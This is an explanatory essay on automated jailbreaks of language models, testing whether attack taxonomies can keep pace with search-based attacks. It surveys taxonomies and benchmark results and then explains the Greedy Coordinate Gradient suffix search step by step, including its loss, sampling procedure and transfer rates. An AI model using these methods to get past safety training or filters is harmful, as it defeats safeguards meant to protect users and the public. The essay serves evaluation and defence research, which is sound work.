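# Automated Jailbreaks and the Limits of Attack Taxonomies

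## Jailbreaks, attack families and the argument to be tested

A jailbreak is an input that makes an AI model produce something that its safety training, or the safeguards around it, should prevent. People wrote the early ones by hand, often asking a chatbot to play a character without rules. Since 2023 researchers have also written programs that search for jailbreaks. Testers sort the jailbreaks they find into attack families, named groups that share a feature such as role-play or encoding. A taxonomy is a scheme that assigns attacks to families by a stated rule. Software security engineers similarly sort flaws into classes of programming mistake, which helps them find and remove the flaws. It is an open question whether a list of jailbreak families can help in the same way once attackers have search programs.

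### From prompt to reply

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary: how likely that one is to come next. The program running the model picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. A reply of a few hundred words takes a few hundred of these steps, and the probability of the whole reply is the product of the steps:

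P(reply | prompt) = P(t₁ | prompt) × P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × P(t₃ | prompt, t₁, t₂) × …

Here t₁, t₂, … are the tokens of the reply. The prompt appears in every factor, so a small change to it can change all of them. The opening tokens also matter a lot because every later token depends on them, so a reply that begins as a refusal will usually continue as one.

The prompt combines the user's message, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the earlier conversation and any web page or document the model is working with into one sequence of tokens. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces many weaknesses of these systems to the fact that instructions and data share one channel, as they do in SQL injection, a decades-old attack on databases.

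### Refusals and filters

Developers first pre-train a model to predict the next token across an enormous amount of internet text. After this stage, the model does not reliably refuse requests, and it continues a request for a poison recipe the way similar text continued in its training data. Developers then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of good answers. In the last stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they collect human judgements about which of two replies is better, train a second model to predict those judgements, and adjust the first model so that its replies score well. The model learns to refuse in both of the later stages, because some of the sample answers decline a harmful request and raters prefer the reply that declines.

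A model learns when to refuse through training, not from rules written by a programmer. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its probabilities, until a refusal is the likely response to requests like those it was trained to refuse. Training doesn't always teach a simple choice between answering and refusing. With its GPT-5 models, OpenAI introduced "safe-completions", a form of training that rewards a safe answer instead of a correct guess about the user's intentions. OpenAI did this because of dual-use subjects such as biology, where a general answer may be harmless and a detailed one dangerous. To jailbreak a model trained this way, an attacker has to extract the forbidden detail, not just get an answer.

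Large developers also put filters around the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and outputs during a conversation and block the ones that look dangerous. Anthropic deliberately sets them to let through only requests that look clearly safe, which means they also block some ordinary work that is probably harmless. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists similar layers for GPT-6 Astra: trained refusals, system-level classifiers, and offline detection of abuse. But the layers are not fully independent. NIST warns that attackers can target the detectors too, and that a detector may fail on the same inputs as the model it monitors.

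A claim that a jailbreak worked is incomplete unless it specifies which layers of defense were switched on. For example, the jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cover the model without the classifiers that surround it in the public product.

### What counts as success

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences, write the definition out formally. Take a harmful request H that the model M would normally refuse. The attacker applies some transformation T to it, by rewording it, say, or adding text. The attack succeeds if

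Judge( M(T(H)), H ) = true,

which means that a judge, human or automatic, finds that the reply fulfils the original request. The judge compares the reply with H and not with T(H), because the transformation may have changed the wording so much that the intent no longer shows.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get around the developer's rules, from prompt injections, in which a bad actor works against the user's intent. A typical injection is an instruction hidden in a web page or email, which an AI assistant reads and obeys at the user's expense.

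Attackers differ in what they can see. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would raise or lower the probability of a chosen output. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has this access to it. A black-box attacker sees only the model's replies. Some services also return token probabilities, which Nasr and colleagues count as a kind of black-box access, while Hong, Feng and colleagues (2025), in another survey titled *SoK*, call it grey-box.

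The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, on which it works. The figure depends on the judge, the choice of requests and the number of tries. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of working, independent of the others. If the attacker gets a hundred attempts at each request, and a request counts as broken when any of them works, the same attack on the same model has a success rate of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons mix up quantities in this way, and they liken it to comparing two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. In its tests with attackers that adjust over several turns, OpenAI states the number of attempts allowed, n, and the model passes only if it avoids unsafe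 help in all n.

### Why testers sort attacks into families

Grouping attacks into families helps testers see what they have left out, which a count of prompts can't show. Someone who has tried five hundred role-play prompts has, in a sense, tried only one attack. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks into a grid of 24 cells by what the attacker wants and the kind of defence the attack gets around. Three major public benchmarks together covered at most six of those cells.

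Defenders also need attack families for training data, because labeling examples by tactic shows which kinds a classifier's training set lacks. Hong and colleagues released a collection of 445,752 distinct jailbreak entries, each a system prompt paired with a user prompt, with light labels that include the tactic. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) takes a similar approach to detection, starting from a taxonomy of seven families.

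Reporting in the field is also somewhat inconsistent. Iyer and colleagues found one well-known search method under 29 different names across 376 papers. A shared vocabulary matters in practice too. In June 2026 the US government learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed the safeguards on Anthropic's model Fable 5. The government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic considered the technique minor and thought it exposed nothing that weaker models could not do, but there was no agreed scale for rating its severity. In July Anthropic published a draft scale with five levels, based on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to obtain. The scale does not classify jailbreaks by kind, which still requires a taxonomy.

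### Attacks found by search

An automated attack is a jailbreak produced by a loop. The program proposes candidate prompts, scores each by how close it came to success, and uses the better ones to make the next batch. Nasr and colleagues find this structure behind most attacks that adapt to their target, whether the proposals come from gradients, random changes to earlier prompts, or another language model. For example, in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026), one language model receives a description of the forbidden behaviour, writes a prompt, reads the target's reply and tries again, for at most ten rounds, while a classifier decides whether any reply counts as success. If a filter is guarding the target, the attacker model receives only what the filter lets through, so its later attempts have to get past both the filter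 and the target. This makes the attack adaptive, whereas a static attack replays a prompt fixed in advance. The loop works on prompts and scores, and does not require a candidate to belong to a named family.

### The argument

That last point is the seed of an argument against relying on lists of families at all. It has five premises.

1. Search can produce successful attacks without practical limit.
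2. People abstract taxonomies from attacks they have already seen.
3. Some of what search finds lies outside the families, or fits them in name only.
4. Fixes aimed at the listed families therefore leave other attacks working.
5. Software differs, because its vulnerabilities trace to discrete defects that engineers can locate and remove by class.

The conclusion is that a list of jailbreak families cannot do for models what weakness classes (the named types of programming mistake) do for software.

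Premise 1 is compatible with a short and complete list of attack families, because a short list could cover an endless supply of attacks, just as one short rule covers infinitely many even numbers. The argument therefore depends on premise 3 for attacks that the list misses, and premise 2 gives a reason to expect some. Premise 5 is needed because the conclusion compares models with software. If software classes missed attacks in the same way, premises 1 to 4 could all be true and models would still be no worse off than software.

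The claim in premise 1 goes back to 2023, when Zou, Wang and colleagues, in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used automated search to find strings of characters that make a model comply when a user appends them to a request. They wrote that automation allows a "virtually unlimited number of such attacks". The sections "Suffixes found by gradient search" and "Attacker models and fuzzers" test whether the methods can produce that many. "In what sense the attack space is unbounded" then deals with the wording of the premise, since a million strings that differ by one character can be counted as a million attacks or as one.

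Premise 2 concerns how taxonomies are made. Iyer and colleagues based theirs on 932 published papers. *Guarding the Guardrails* takes its seven families from earlier schemes and from attacks that its authors collected in a red-teaming challenge, an organised attempt to break models. The section "What a taxonomy of jailbreaks classifies" tests the premise against existing schemes and the rules they use.

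Premise 3 covers two different failures. An attack may match no family, or it may match one so loose that the label gives little information about how the attack works or what would stop it. Iyer and colleagues count 60 categories in their own scheme that each hold ten or more distinct techniques. They also classify methods of discovering attacks separately from types of attack, so an attack is not a new type merely because it was found by search. "Whether automated attacks are new in kind" tests premise 3.

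Premise 4 requires evidence about defences. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and OpenAI reruns the jailbreaks from earlier test periods to check that its safeguards still cover them. Both measures address known attacks, but the premise concerns attacks that nobody has reported yet, including those an attacker builds after studying the fix. "Whether fixes for known families stop searched attacks" tests this premise.

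Developers sometimes draw the contrast in premise 5. Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that no software is immune to vulnerabilities, but says they are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks. Zou and colleagues doubted that developers could ever fully patch the behaviour they had found, noting that ten years of work had not solved similar attacks on image recognition. "How software vulnerabilities trace back to defects" tests the software side of the comparison, and "What the evidence supports" returns to the conclusion in light of all five premises.

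## What a taxonomy of jailbreaks classifies

Premise 2 is that people derive taxonomies from attacks they have already seen. Testing it requires knowing what the taxonomies classify, and published taxonomies differ on this more than their similar labels suggest. Some sort prompts by how they read. Others sort them by how the attacker found them, which weakness in the model lets them through, or what harm results. Several mix these criteria in one list, so a single attack can fit two entries.

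### Four bases of classification

Suppose an attacker asks a model for help with fraud and adds one of the character strings that Zou and colleagues found by search. This attack can be correctly labeled in four ways. Based on its text, it is a meaningless suffix. Based on how it was made, it is optimization-based, because a program found the string with the help of the model's gradients. It can also be classified under poor robustness, the weakness that lets small changes in the input cause large changes in the output, or under fraud, the subject of the model's reply.

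A jailbreak string is "optimization-based" if a search produced it, whatever the string looks like. The search can produce fluent English, and once someone publishes the string, anyone can paste it into a chat without running a search. So the same string correctly belongs both to the optimization-based class and to a family defined by surface features.

*BELLS-O* (2026), an evaluation of the systems that supervise a model's traffic, shows how easily a prompt's origin and its appearance can be confused. It excludes prompts produced by gradient optimization or an attacker model, on the ground that they are tied to the model used to find them. Yet its list of obfuscation techniques, which classifies prompts by appearance, includes the adversarial suffix alongside ASCII art and rarely used languages. A suffix found by gradient optimization therefore matches a listed technique but is excluded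 because of how it was produced.

Harm is the easiest basis of classification to separate from the others. In *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) set out the taxonomy of MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks. It lists hazards, such as violent crime or privacy violations, separately from attacks, because one attack can serve many hazards and an attacker can reach one hazard in many ways. *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) criticises most existing schemes for capturing only surface form or generation method. It instead sorts harmful prompts by the kind of cyber-attack they serve, such as phishing or denial of service, with several models voting on the label. These labels help a security team judge what is at stake but give little help to someone repairing a safeguard, since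 a role-play prompt and an encoded prompt that both ask for a phishing email get the same label.

### Lists that mix the bases

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) needed a varied set of attacks for *JailMeter*, which tests a method of judging whether a jailbreak has worked, so they sorted eleven attacks into five types taken from an earlier survey. People write manual jailbreaks, search algorithms refine optimization-based ones, and other language models write generation-based ones. Implicit jailbreaks hide the request in code, a cipher or a nested story, and multi-turn jailbreaks spread it over several messages. The first three types are defined by who or what produces the attack, the fourth by how the request is disguised, and the fifth by how the conversation is structured.

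Some of the placements are odd as a result. Two of the eleven attacks show the model examples of harmful compliance, but one is classed as optimization-based, because a random search picks the examples, and the other as generation-based. An attack that rewords requests into the past tense also counts as generation-based, although the same sentence typed by a person would be a manual jailbreak. Another attack cuts the request into harmless-looking fragments and sends them one at a time. It is classed as multi-turn, although it also hides the request, which is the defining feature of the implicit type. Huang and colleagues had a practical reason for a coarse scheme, because the literature also contains attacks that are not prompts, such as changing the settings by which a model picks its tokens. The scheme is good enough for choosing eleven attacks that are not all alike, but it would be a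 poor basis for claiming that a test had covered the field.

Xu and colleagues sort part of the literature into attacks that use signals such as token probabilities, attacks that use another language model, attacks that run over several turns, and attacks that exploit a specific flaw. They describe each category as a distinct mechanism and classify an attack that fits more than one by its "dominant mechanism". But a single attack could fit all four if it used an attacker model and token probabilities, ran over several turns, and exploited the target's weakness in some language.

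A cleaner approach is to take the method of discovery out of the list. *Guarding the Guardrails*, by Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, has seven families based on how the prompt works on the model:

- impersonation and fictional scenarios;
- privilege escalation, where the prompt pretends to have special authority;
- persuasion;
- cognitive overload, where the prompt buries the request in a complicated task;
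- encoding and obfuscation;
- goal conflict, where the prompt sets another instruction against the safety rules;
- data poisoning, which here means filling the conversation with false premises or bad examples.

An eighth label, "Automatic Attacks", stands outside the seven as what Giarrusso and colleagues call an orthogonal dimension.

They tested the scheme with 48 master's students, who attacked a small Italian and English model in two-hour sessions. The students produced 1,364 conversations, of which 185 succeeded. Most conversations needed more than one label, for a total of 2,296 labels across the seven families. The students had no time to run an optimizer, but they could paste in triggers that earlier researchers had found by search. Such triggers appeared in 51 conversations and worked in 12 of them, or 23.5%. This was the highest success rate of any label, though 12 successes against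 one small model are weak evidence for a ranking. Rates for the seven families ranged from 9.4% for obfuscation to 17.2% for data poisoning, and requests that used no technique worked 6.4% of the time.

Even this taxonomy doesn't fully separate what an attack does from how it was produced. Its obfuscation family has a subtype for short trigger phrases, which explicitly includes those generated by an optimizer. Annotators also used "Automatic Attacks" in place of a family label whenever an attack relied mainly on a trigger found by search. This makes "Automatic Attacks" an eighth family, defined by how its attacks were produced, rather than an independent label that could be added to any family.

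### One prompt, one leaf

The MLCommons taxonomy is the most deliberate attempt to fix these problems. The consortium's earlier jailbreak benchmark grouped prompts under loose descriptive labels. Maple and colleagues argue that well-known styles such as role-play then crowd out less visible ones, and that an auditor cannot check a claim of coverage when nobody has defined the range of attacks to be covered. A model may also appear to improve from one release to the next only because the mix of attacks has changed.

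Maple and colleagues set six requirements for their taxonomy. It must cover only single prompts and group them by mechanism at the top level. Every prompt must belong to exactly one leaf, the lowest level of the tree. Each branching point must use a single criterion, each category must contain attacks that testers can run, and the categories together must cover the major ways of getting past safeguards. The resulting taxonomy has four families: perturbation (changing the wording or spelling), encoding abuse, overt carriers (open instructions to break the rules, or a role to play), and composition and ordering (how the parts of a prompt fit together). These divide into eight categories and seventeen leaves. Maple and colleagues also rate eight earlier taxonomies against the requirements, and none meets more than three. But they wrote the requirements for their own purpose, so the rating mainly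 shows that the earlier taxonomies had different purposes.

Classification still depends partly on how a prompt was discovered, although branch membership is supposed to depend only on the prompt's observable properties. The perturbation family is divided into "plain" perturbations, which an attacker edits by hand for one prompt, and "transfer" perturbations, which automated rewriting or long probing produces for reuse. Both groups include paraphrases, so an annotator given only a paraphrased request cannot always tell which leaf it belongs to without knowing who or what wrote it.

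Attacks that combine techniques are the other difficulty. The taxonomy puts a prompt under the leaf for its main mechanism if one clearly dominates, and otherwise leaves it out, reserving it for a later version. This keeps the counts unambiguous but excludes some attacks that a capable attacker might well prefer.

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, ran attacks from the scheme on eight open-weight models, using 264 harmful requests spread over eleven hazards. Unsafe replies rose from 11.08% for the plain requests to 18.65% under attack. The benchmark includes at least one attack from each of the eight categories, but it has only twelve attacks, each assigned to one leaf, so at least five of the seventeen leaves go untested. The results also leave out one of the twelve because the automatic judge could not handle it. The taxonomy was designed largely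 to make such gaps easy to state.

### Where the classes come from

The way MLCommons built its tree supports premise 2 rather directly. The team searched practitioners' lists of attacks and the literature from 2015 to 2025. It drafted four top-level families from existing taxonomies and experience, then placed the collected attacks in the draft one by one, splitting and merging branches where they did not fit. It stopped when every collected attack had exactly one leaf and every leaf had at least one documented attack. Under that rule, the tree cannot keep a leaf for an attack that nobody has documented. For an unexpected attack, Maple and colleagues prescribe stating what is new about it, looking for others that use the same trick, and adding a branch if the trick recurs. This is a sensible way to keep a taxonomy up to date, and it is designed to run after the attack has appeared.

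The families in *Guarding the Guardrails* have a similar origin, but *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) starts with how developers train a model and identifies three gaps that training must leave: mismatched generalization (safety training covers less ground than pre-training), competing objectives (being helpful can conflict with being harmless) and a lack of adversarial robustness. It then sorts the published attacks into these three classes and a fourth for mixtures.

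A scheme of this kind can cover attacks that nobody has made. Peláez-González and colleagues found no research on attacks that create competing objectives through images, but they could still describe one, which would put the main request in the picture and the conflicting aim in the text, or the reverse. So premise 2 is true of the lists that testers mostly use, but not of every taxonomy. It is partly true of this one, though, because two of the three weaknesses come from a 2023 study by other researchers, who proposed them to explain jailbreaks that already worked.

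The theory is also hard to apply, because classifying an attack requires knowing why it works, and the prompt alone doesn't show that. Peláez-González and colleagues say that the reasons safeguards fail remain insufficiently understood. For example, they list PAIR among the attacks on competing objectives and TAP among those on adversarial robustness, although the two methods are closely related. Both use one language model to write and revise prompts for another, and the five-type scheme in *JailMeter* puts them in the same class.

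### Three attacks under two schemes

The following table applies two of these schemes to three attacks. The schemes are the seven families, with their extra label for automatic attacks, and the training weaknesses, with their class for mixtures. The first attack is the meaningless suffix from above. The second is a fluent cover story, written by an attacker model, that presents the request as part of some legitimate work. The third combines a request in cipher, a role for the model to play, and a final suffix found by search.

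| Attack | Seven families | Training weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningless suffix | "Automatic Attacks", outside the seven, though the text also fits obfuscation | Adversarial robustness |
| Fluent cover story written by a model | Impersonation and fictional scenarios | Competing objectives or adversarial robustness |
| Cipher, role and suffix together | Impersonation plus obfuscation | Mixed (all three weaknesses) |

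The two schemes have trouble with different attacks. The suffix is a textbook case of poor robustness, but it has no obvious place among the seven families, because they describe ways of influencing a model through language and the suffix is a string without meaning. The cover story is easy to place among the families, since any reader can recognize it as a cover story, whoever wrote it. Its place among the weaknesses is less clear because it depends on why the attack works. The legitimate purpose might engage the model's objective of being helpful, or some accident of the wording might have moved the request just past the point where the model refuses.

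Each scheme has to treat the stack as a special case. One gives it several labels, while the other calls it mixed and records which weaknesses it combines. The MLCommons rules would classify the prompt by its dominant mechanism, or set it aside if none dominated. Stacks are not rare. Peláez-González and colleagues list ten published text attacks as mixed, two of which combine all three weaknesses. They consider mixed attacks the most persistent threat because a defence against one weakness leaves the others open.

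### Exhaustive, exclusive and predictive

Three properties of a taxonomy are easy to run together. Write F(a) for the set of families that a scheme's rules assign to an attack a. The scheme is exhaustive if F(a) always contains at least one family, and exclusive if it never contains more than one. It is predictive if knowing F(a) improves a forecast about the attack, either of whether it will work on a given model or of whether a given fix will stop it. For the first kind of forecast,

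P(a works on model m | F(a)) should differ usefully from P(a works on model m),

and attacks that share a family should behave alike.

Adding a class called "other" makes any scheme exhaustive. Making the classes exclusive is almost as easy, since any tie-breaking rule will do. A scheme that sorted jailbreaks by whether they have an even or odd number of characters would be worthless, even though it would put every attack, including future ones, in exactly one class.

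The objection that some new attack "fits no family" is therefore weaker than it seems, because a defender of the taxonomy can always make it fit. MLCommons forbids catch-all categories partly for this reason, so its taxonomy is exhaustive only for the attacks its team collected. Membership in a family matters if it helps predict which attacks will work and what will stop them, and experiments can test whether it does.

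### Thirty attacks on a grid

The best data on the first half of that question come from *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. *Jailbreak Foundry* uses AI agents to rebuild attacks from different papers so that they can be compared directly. One agent reads a jailbreak paper and writes a specification, a second turns it into code for a shared framework, and a third checks the code line by line against the specification. The process takes 28 minutes per attack on average.

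The agents reproduced 30 attacks. They could consult the original code for 22 of them and had only the paper for the other 8. Under each paper's own conditions, the reproductions came within 5.7 percentage points of the published success rate on average, and the largest differences were 16 points below and 20 above. Fang and colleagues then ran all 30 attacks against ten models, using the same set of harmful requests and the same judge, GPT-4o.

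They classify each attack twice. One label describes the search: whether the method writes a single prompt, samples several and keeps the best, adapts using its own internal state, or revises in response to the target's replies. The other describes the carrier, meaning how the prompt packages the request. It may reword the request, wrap it in a story or role, wrap it in a formal structure such as code, scramble it for the model to reconstruct, or combine several of these. Keeping the two labels separate avoids the muddle of the five-type scheme, and lets PAIR and TAP share a cell. In their conference slides, Fang and colleagues count the attacks in each cell:

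| Search | Rewording | Story or role | Formal structure | Scrambling | Several |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 2 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Sampling | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Internal state | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Target's replies | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Eight of the twenty cells are empty, which bears on premise 2 because a grid has places for attacks that are not in the collection. Formal structure was the most successful carrier, at 66.0% on average over all models, and revising in response to the target was the most successful search, at 60.3%, but none of the 30 attacks combines them. A tester can see this gap in the grid and fill it, while a plain list of known families would not show it. An attack that fills an empty cell might not work, and someone may already have tried it, since Fang and colleagues took only papers that reported results on one of two standard sets of requests.

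The grid has no cell for gradient attacks because the study covers black-box and grey-box methods and leaves white-box ones to future work. A suffix found by search would need another column anyway, because it does not reword, wrap or scramble the request. The figures that follow cannot resolve any question about the attacks that started the argument over unlimited search.

### What a label predicts

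Attack success rates vary widely within a single model. On GPT-5.1, a 2025 model and OpenAI's newest commercial model in the set, the 30 attacks succeeded 29.5% of the time on average, but six never worked and the most successful worked 94% of the time. Fang and colleagues conclude that a single robustness score hides large pockets of vulnerability. If family labels are predictive, they should explain much of this variation.

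For some families, the labels are related to how often attacks succeed. Formal structure averaged a 65.2% success rate on GPT-5.1, more than twice the model's overall rate. The MLCommons benchmark shows a similar pattern with different attacks, models and category names. Its two most successful categories, "role-play and templates" and "wrappers and schemas", correspond roughly to the two strongest carriers in the grid. Two teams with separate schemes would be unlikely to agree this way if the labels were arbitrary.

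By contrast, someone who knew only that an attack scrambled the request would have had little idea how well it would work on GPT-5.1. The eleven attacks in the scrambling column averaged 26.0%, but two of them, variants of one method from a single paper, reached 94% and 90%. At least one of the other nine scored zero, and if 26.0% is a plain average, those nine averaged about 11%.

The same two variants also account for a finding about search. Fang and colleagues report that sampling beats revision on GPT-5.1, by 50.9% to 26.8%, while revision beats sampling on GPT-4, by 71.5% to 45.0%. They suggest that feedback helps only against targets whose refusals are informative. But only five attacks use sampling, and without the two variants the other three average about 23.5% on GPT-5.1, slightly below revision, so the reversal disappears. With so few attacks per class, one method's success can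 be mistaken for a property of the whole class.

An attack family's success rate also varies between models. Formal structure, so effective against GPT-5.1, had an average success rate of 2.1% against GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from the same company. That model looked the most robust of the ten, with an average attack success rate of 9.13% and no successes for half the attacks, yet one scrambling attack succeeded against it 82% of the time. Testers therefore have to measure each family's success rate again for each new model. The figures also depend on the judge. Huang and colleagues checked eight existing judging methods against 330 human-labelled replies and found that the methods' accuracy ranged from 29% to 81%.

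These results strengthen a criticism that Fang and colleagues make of frozen benchmarks. A benchmark fixes its attacks on the day of release, while new papers keep appearing (Fang and colleagues cite a count of 258 on jailbreaks from 2022 to 2024), so it misses a growing share of attacks. Covering every family does not make up for this. The two variants that did best against GPT-5.1 are scrambling attacks from October 2025, so a benchmark frozen a month earlier could have included eight attacks from the scrambling column and still missed both.

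*Jailbreak Foundry* does not test defences, so it leaves open whether an attack's label predicts what will fix it. Peláez-González and colleagues took defences into account when designing their scheme. Within the class of robustness attacks, they group methods by the access they need, by whether they alter the request or add new text, and by whether the result is readable. They record the search method but do not group by it, because it is harder to build a defence against a particular search algorithm. In their example, readability predicts whether a defence will work, regardless of the search algorithm. A filter that flags improbable text easily detects an unreadable suffix, whichever algorithm found it, but misses a fluent paraphrase.

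A small experiment in *Guarding the Guardrails* comes closer to measuring how much a taxonomy helps. Giarrusso and colleagues gave GPT-5 the user's side of 91 conversations in which a student had successfully jailbroken a model, and asked whether the user was attempting a jailbreak. GPT-5 recognised 65.9% of them without the taxonomy and 78.0% with it in the instructions. Because all 91 were jailbreaks, the test cannot show whether GPT-5 got better at telling jailbreaks from harmless conversations or just became more likely to label any conversation a jailbreak. GPT-5 was also asked to name the techniques. With the taxonomy, it found on average only 26% of the families that the human annotators had assigned, compared with 22% without it. The taxonomy seems to have helped GPT-5 notice more attacks, but it still missed most of the families they belonged to.

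## Suffixes found by gradient search

Premise 1, that search can produce successful attacks without practical limit, began with a gradient-based method, although none of the thirty attacks on the *Jailbreak Foundry* grid uses gradients. Zou and colleagues named the method Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). It builds the suffix, the string that follows the harmful request, by swapping one token at a time and keeping the swaps that make the model more likely to comply. Earlier automatic searches had worked so poorly that some researchers reported they could not get reliable attacks from them.

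### What the search minimizes

A search needs a score that improves gradually. Whether the model gave a harmful answer is a poor score, because almost every early candidate fails and the failures all look the same. Zou and colleagues instead measure how likely the model is to start its reply in a chosen way. For each request they write a target, a short opening that agrees to the request and restates it. For a suffix s, the loss is

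L(s) = −log P(target opening | request followed by s).

The token-forcing loss is about 13.8 if the model assigns the opening a one-in-a-million probability, and about 0.1 if the probability is 90%. The loss works because a model that has begun to agree usually continues agreeing, just as one that has begun to refuse usually continues refusing.

Using a complete harmful answer as the target would tie the search to one wording when many would do. A single agreeable word is too loose, since a suffix telling the model to forget the request and tell a joke would also make that word likely. Zou and colleagues include the request in the target to rule this out, but it doesn't always work. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes a suffix, optimized over 25 harmful requests, that got two Qwen2.5 models to do something other than what was asked,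 such as give fitness tips. Their replies averaged below 0.05 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. The loss measures only the opening, which makes a harmful answer likely but doesn't guarantee one.

In *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024) argue that most of the difficulty lies in the first token of the target response. They split the search in two, working on that token alone before turning to the rest. With the same total of 500 steps, this raised the success rate on Meta's Llama 2 from 19.5% to 39.0%. That makes sense if the model in effect chooses between agreeing and refusing at the first token.

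### One step of the search

Someone attacking an image classifier can make a pixel slightly brighter, see which way the output moves, and continue in that direction. Text doesn't allow such small steps, because no token is halfway between "cat" and "dog". Two earlier methods treated tokens as continuous quantities and converted them back into real tokens at the end. Zou and colleagues tested both methods on 100 harmful strings that the model had to reproduce exactly, and neither succeeded on any of them.

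GCG uses the gradient only as a hint. The program represents the token at position i as a list of numbers, one for each token in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the token in use and zeros elsewhere. The gradient of the loss with respect to that list, gᵢ, has one number per vocabulary token too, so it estimates the effect of every possible swap at once. Replacing token a with token b changes the loss by roughly

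L(new) − L(old) ≈ gᵢ[b] − gᵢ[a].

The last term is the same for every b, so the program can rank replacements by gᵢ[b] alone, with the most negative first. The ranking is rough, because a gradient describes very small changes and swapping a token is a large one. The program therefore tests a sample of the promising swaps. With the standard settings and a 20-token suffix, one step goes like this:

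1. The program computes the gradient at all 20 positions and lists the 256 best-ranked replacements for each.
2. It makes 512 copies of the suffix, and in each copy it swaps one token, choosing the position and the replacement at random from those lists.
3. It runs the model on every copy and calculates the exact loss.
4. It keeps the copy with the lowest loss and starts the next step from there.

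With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 20-token suffix has 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 possible swaps at each step. Testing all of them for a single step would take more tests than the entire standard search, which tests 512 candidates at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in total. The search uses the gradient to narrow the 640,000 swaps to 5,120, then randomly samples 512 of those to test.

Details of the sampling matter a great deal. AutoPrompt, an older method, is almost identical to GCG but fixes one position in advance at each step and considers replacements only there. With the same number of tests, AutoPrompt made the open model Vicuna produce 25% of the exact strings, compared with 88% for GCG. On Llama 2, the figures were 3% for AutoPrompt and 57% for GCG.

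The number of possible 20-token suffixes is

32,000²⁰ ≈ 10⁹⁰,

so a standard search tests about one in 5 × 10⁸⁴ of them. But 10⁹⁰ is a count of strings, and premise 1 needs a supply of strings that work. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, provide some evidence on this. They ran GCG 100 times, with different random seeds, on each of 100 harmful requests, which gave them 10,000 suffixes for each of four small open models. In a further test on Llama 3.2, a model with a billion weights, they tried 2,000 suffixes on 20 requests each. Of the 40,000 combinations, 552 worked, or 1.4%. An attacker can thus always run the program again and get another string, but on a model like this one most of the strings are duds. The premise survives a low yield, since the attacker can discard the failures, but each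 success then costs many runs.

### One suffix for many requests

A suffix that works on a single request is of limited use. To find a universal one, Zou and colleagues add up the losses for several requests and look for a suffix that lowers the total:

L_total(s) = L₁(s) + L₂(s) + … + L₂₅(s).

The search begins with one request and adds the next only when the suffix works on all the earlier ones. This gave better results than starting with all 25 requests at once. When tested on 100 requests not used in the search, the finished suffix worked on 98% with Vicuna and 84% with Llama 2.

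The sum can include several models as well as several requests. Zou and colleagues optimized suffixes on two sizes of Vicuna, and in one case also on two sizes of Guanaco, another open model. They then tested the suffixes on commercial models whose weights they didn't have. At least one suffix worked for 86.6% of 388 requests on GPT-3.5, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2. (Their text gives 53.6% for GPT-4.) On GPT-4, the best single suffix worked 34.5% of the time, compared with 8.0% for the request alone. Zou and colleagues suggested that the OpenAI models were more vulnerable because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs and so resembled those models. They also found that transfer improved during the first half of a search and then declined while the loss kept falling, probably because the suffix was becoming too specialized to the models used to find it.

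### How well suffixes transfer

*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) points out that anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune the refusals away and doesn't need a suffix. Gradient search is therefore mainly a threat if suffixes found on open models also work on closed ones.

Later studies found that the suffixes often don't transfer to other models. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) repeated the search with the same combinations of source models and tried the suffixes on 13 open models. They counted only the improvement over the plain request, and they judged responses with a classifier, whereas Zou and colleagues had looked for refusal phrases. On three of the models, all trained on preference judgements, the average improvement was zero. Suffixes did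 not transfer even between the smaller and larger versions of Llama 2. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They claim only that GCG does not reliably find transferable suffixes, and say that such suffixes may well exist.

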